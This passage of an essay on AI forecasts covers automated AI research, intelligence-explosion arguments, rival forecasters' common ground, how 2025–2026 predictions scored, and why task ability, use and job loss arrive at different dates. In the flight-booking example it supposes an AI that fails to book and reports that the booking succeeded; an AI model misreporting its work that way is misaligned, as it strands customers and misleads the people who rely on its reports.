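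Patel's case for research starts with mathematics. In September an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters much less in machine learning. Mathematicians want new concepts, and often value a proof because it leads to one. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, so a system that continually tests narrow ideas would be very valuable to them.

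Patel's example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had seen how useful its central mechanism, attention, could be. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the whole design two years earlier. If so, AI that quickly combines known ideas could find many similar improvements. But the right combination is much easier to identify after it has worked.

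Automated research could keep improving AI for a while even if nobody built another data centre. A sceptic can object that researchers will run short of chips for their experiments, but Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly soon after research is automated. Other work would then be automated quickly.

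The main question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI research becomes twice as efficient in 12 months, and each further doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before. The doublings would take 12 months, then 8, then about 5, and any number of them would fit into three years, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last because the easy ideas have been used up, only two will fit into the same three years. Erdil accepts that the faster scenario is possible but thinks there is too little evidence to give it more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

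Erdil and Barnett gave further reasons in their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Formal research explains only part of the growth in labor productivity, so automating it would be worth less than automating the much larger amount of ordinary work. Besides reasoning, researchers also run equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course. AI that could do all of this could already do a large share of other jobs, so ordinary automation would be well under way before AI could take over research completely.

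This last argument is stronger for a medical laboratory than for an AI company, where nearly all the work happens on computers. Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), people in the wider economy were using AI to help with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The dates and definitions differ, and Anthropic's staff have unusual access to AI, but the gap is large, and leading work is a more demanding standard than helping with it.

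Erdil and Barnett are right that ordinary work can be automated before AI research is. By July, before any company had automated its research, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion. That money also pays for the chips that AI researchers need.

The two camps disagree less than the dates in the table suggest. Patel expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

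### What rival forecasters agreed on in 2025

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen have also looked for common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that adoption sets the pace. In November 2025, the five published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. All five agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal.

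They thought AI might outscore human experts on all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028, but would probably still fail regularly at tasks that people find fairly simple. None of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will fail.

The two expectations are compatible because a benchmark measures average success, while a customer also cares about the worst case. A human travel agent may choose a flight at an inconvenient time but won't book one to London by accident. AI might misread a website, fail to book anything and report that the booking succeeded. If that happened once in 200 bookings, it would barely affect a benchmark score, but a travel agency with 10,000 bookings a month would have 50 stranded customers every month.

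*AI 2027* said developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected fixes to take much longer, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Parts of the statement quickly became outdated. Its authors all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that at the start of that year AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Kokotajlo and Lifland now also expect systems much like strong AGI sooner than they did then. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 between April and November 2025, but a year later he thought superintelligence was likely in 2027. Because these forecasts moved so far in both directions within 20 months, they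 are best read as summaries of the latest evidence.

### How the forecasts have scored

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
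| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
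| Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and slightly so. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that rule if judged by the company that He and colleagues studied.

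AI Forecast Ledger's results appear to show the opposite, but its sample favors forecasts that are likely to be wrong. By September, it had settled five forecasts, and six more remained open. Four of the five were wrong, including Amodei's and one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest. The first forecasts to be settled are also usually those with the earliest deadlines, which are the most likely to be too early.

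Forecasters have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low. In an earlier survey, 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges that six years later their forecasts looked about right overall.

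The recent errors may have arisen because AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Cotra had the same problem in January 2026. Her median forecast for METR's 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

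Todd also underrated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they start to move. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved. A forecaster who sees a two-point rise and expects another of the same size will predict far too slow an increase.

Forecasts about the economy were more accurate than those about AI's abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd finds none. He forecast that AI companies' revenue would be $225 billion a year at the end of 2026, which may even turn out too high.

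### Why one kind of work can have three dates

AI may be able to do a task years before it does most of that work, and it may do most of the work long before anyone loses a job. Forecasters who predict the dates of different stages will give different answers even if they agree about what will happen.

| Work | AI can do it | AI does it | AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Reliable on small tasks by 2026 | About 90% of changes at one company by April 2026 | Engineers still decide what to build and answer for releases |
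| AI research | Some well-defined tasks of a few days by September 2026 | 3.1 days of agents' work per human workday at OpenAI by August 2026 | People still set priorities and judge results |
| Driving a taxi | Part of the Phoenix area, October 2020 | Over half a million rides a week by November 2026 | Only where driverless taxis operate |

Amodei's forecast belongs in the middle column because it is about writing code, not about programmers' jobs. Suppose developers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that. Each developer saves 27% of their working time, if reading the AI's code takes no extra time. A firm that wants the same amount of software could then manage with 73 developers instead of 100, but would still need all 100 if it could sell 37% more software.

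Geoffrey Hinton's warning about radiologists went straight from what AI would be able to do to what would happen to the job. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast that radiologists would be obsolete as a miss, but Hinton was closer to right about AI's abilities than about the job.

A company could reach even the automated coder milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast without laying anyone off. Suppose its engineers would complete 10 projects a month without AI, AI alone would complete 12, and the two together complete 30. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has reached the milestone. But the engineers still add 18 projects a month, and the company will keep them as long as those projects are worth more than their pay.
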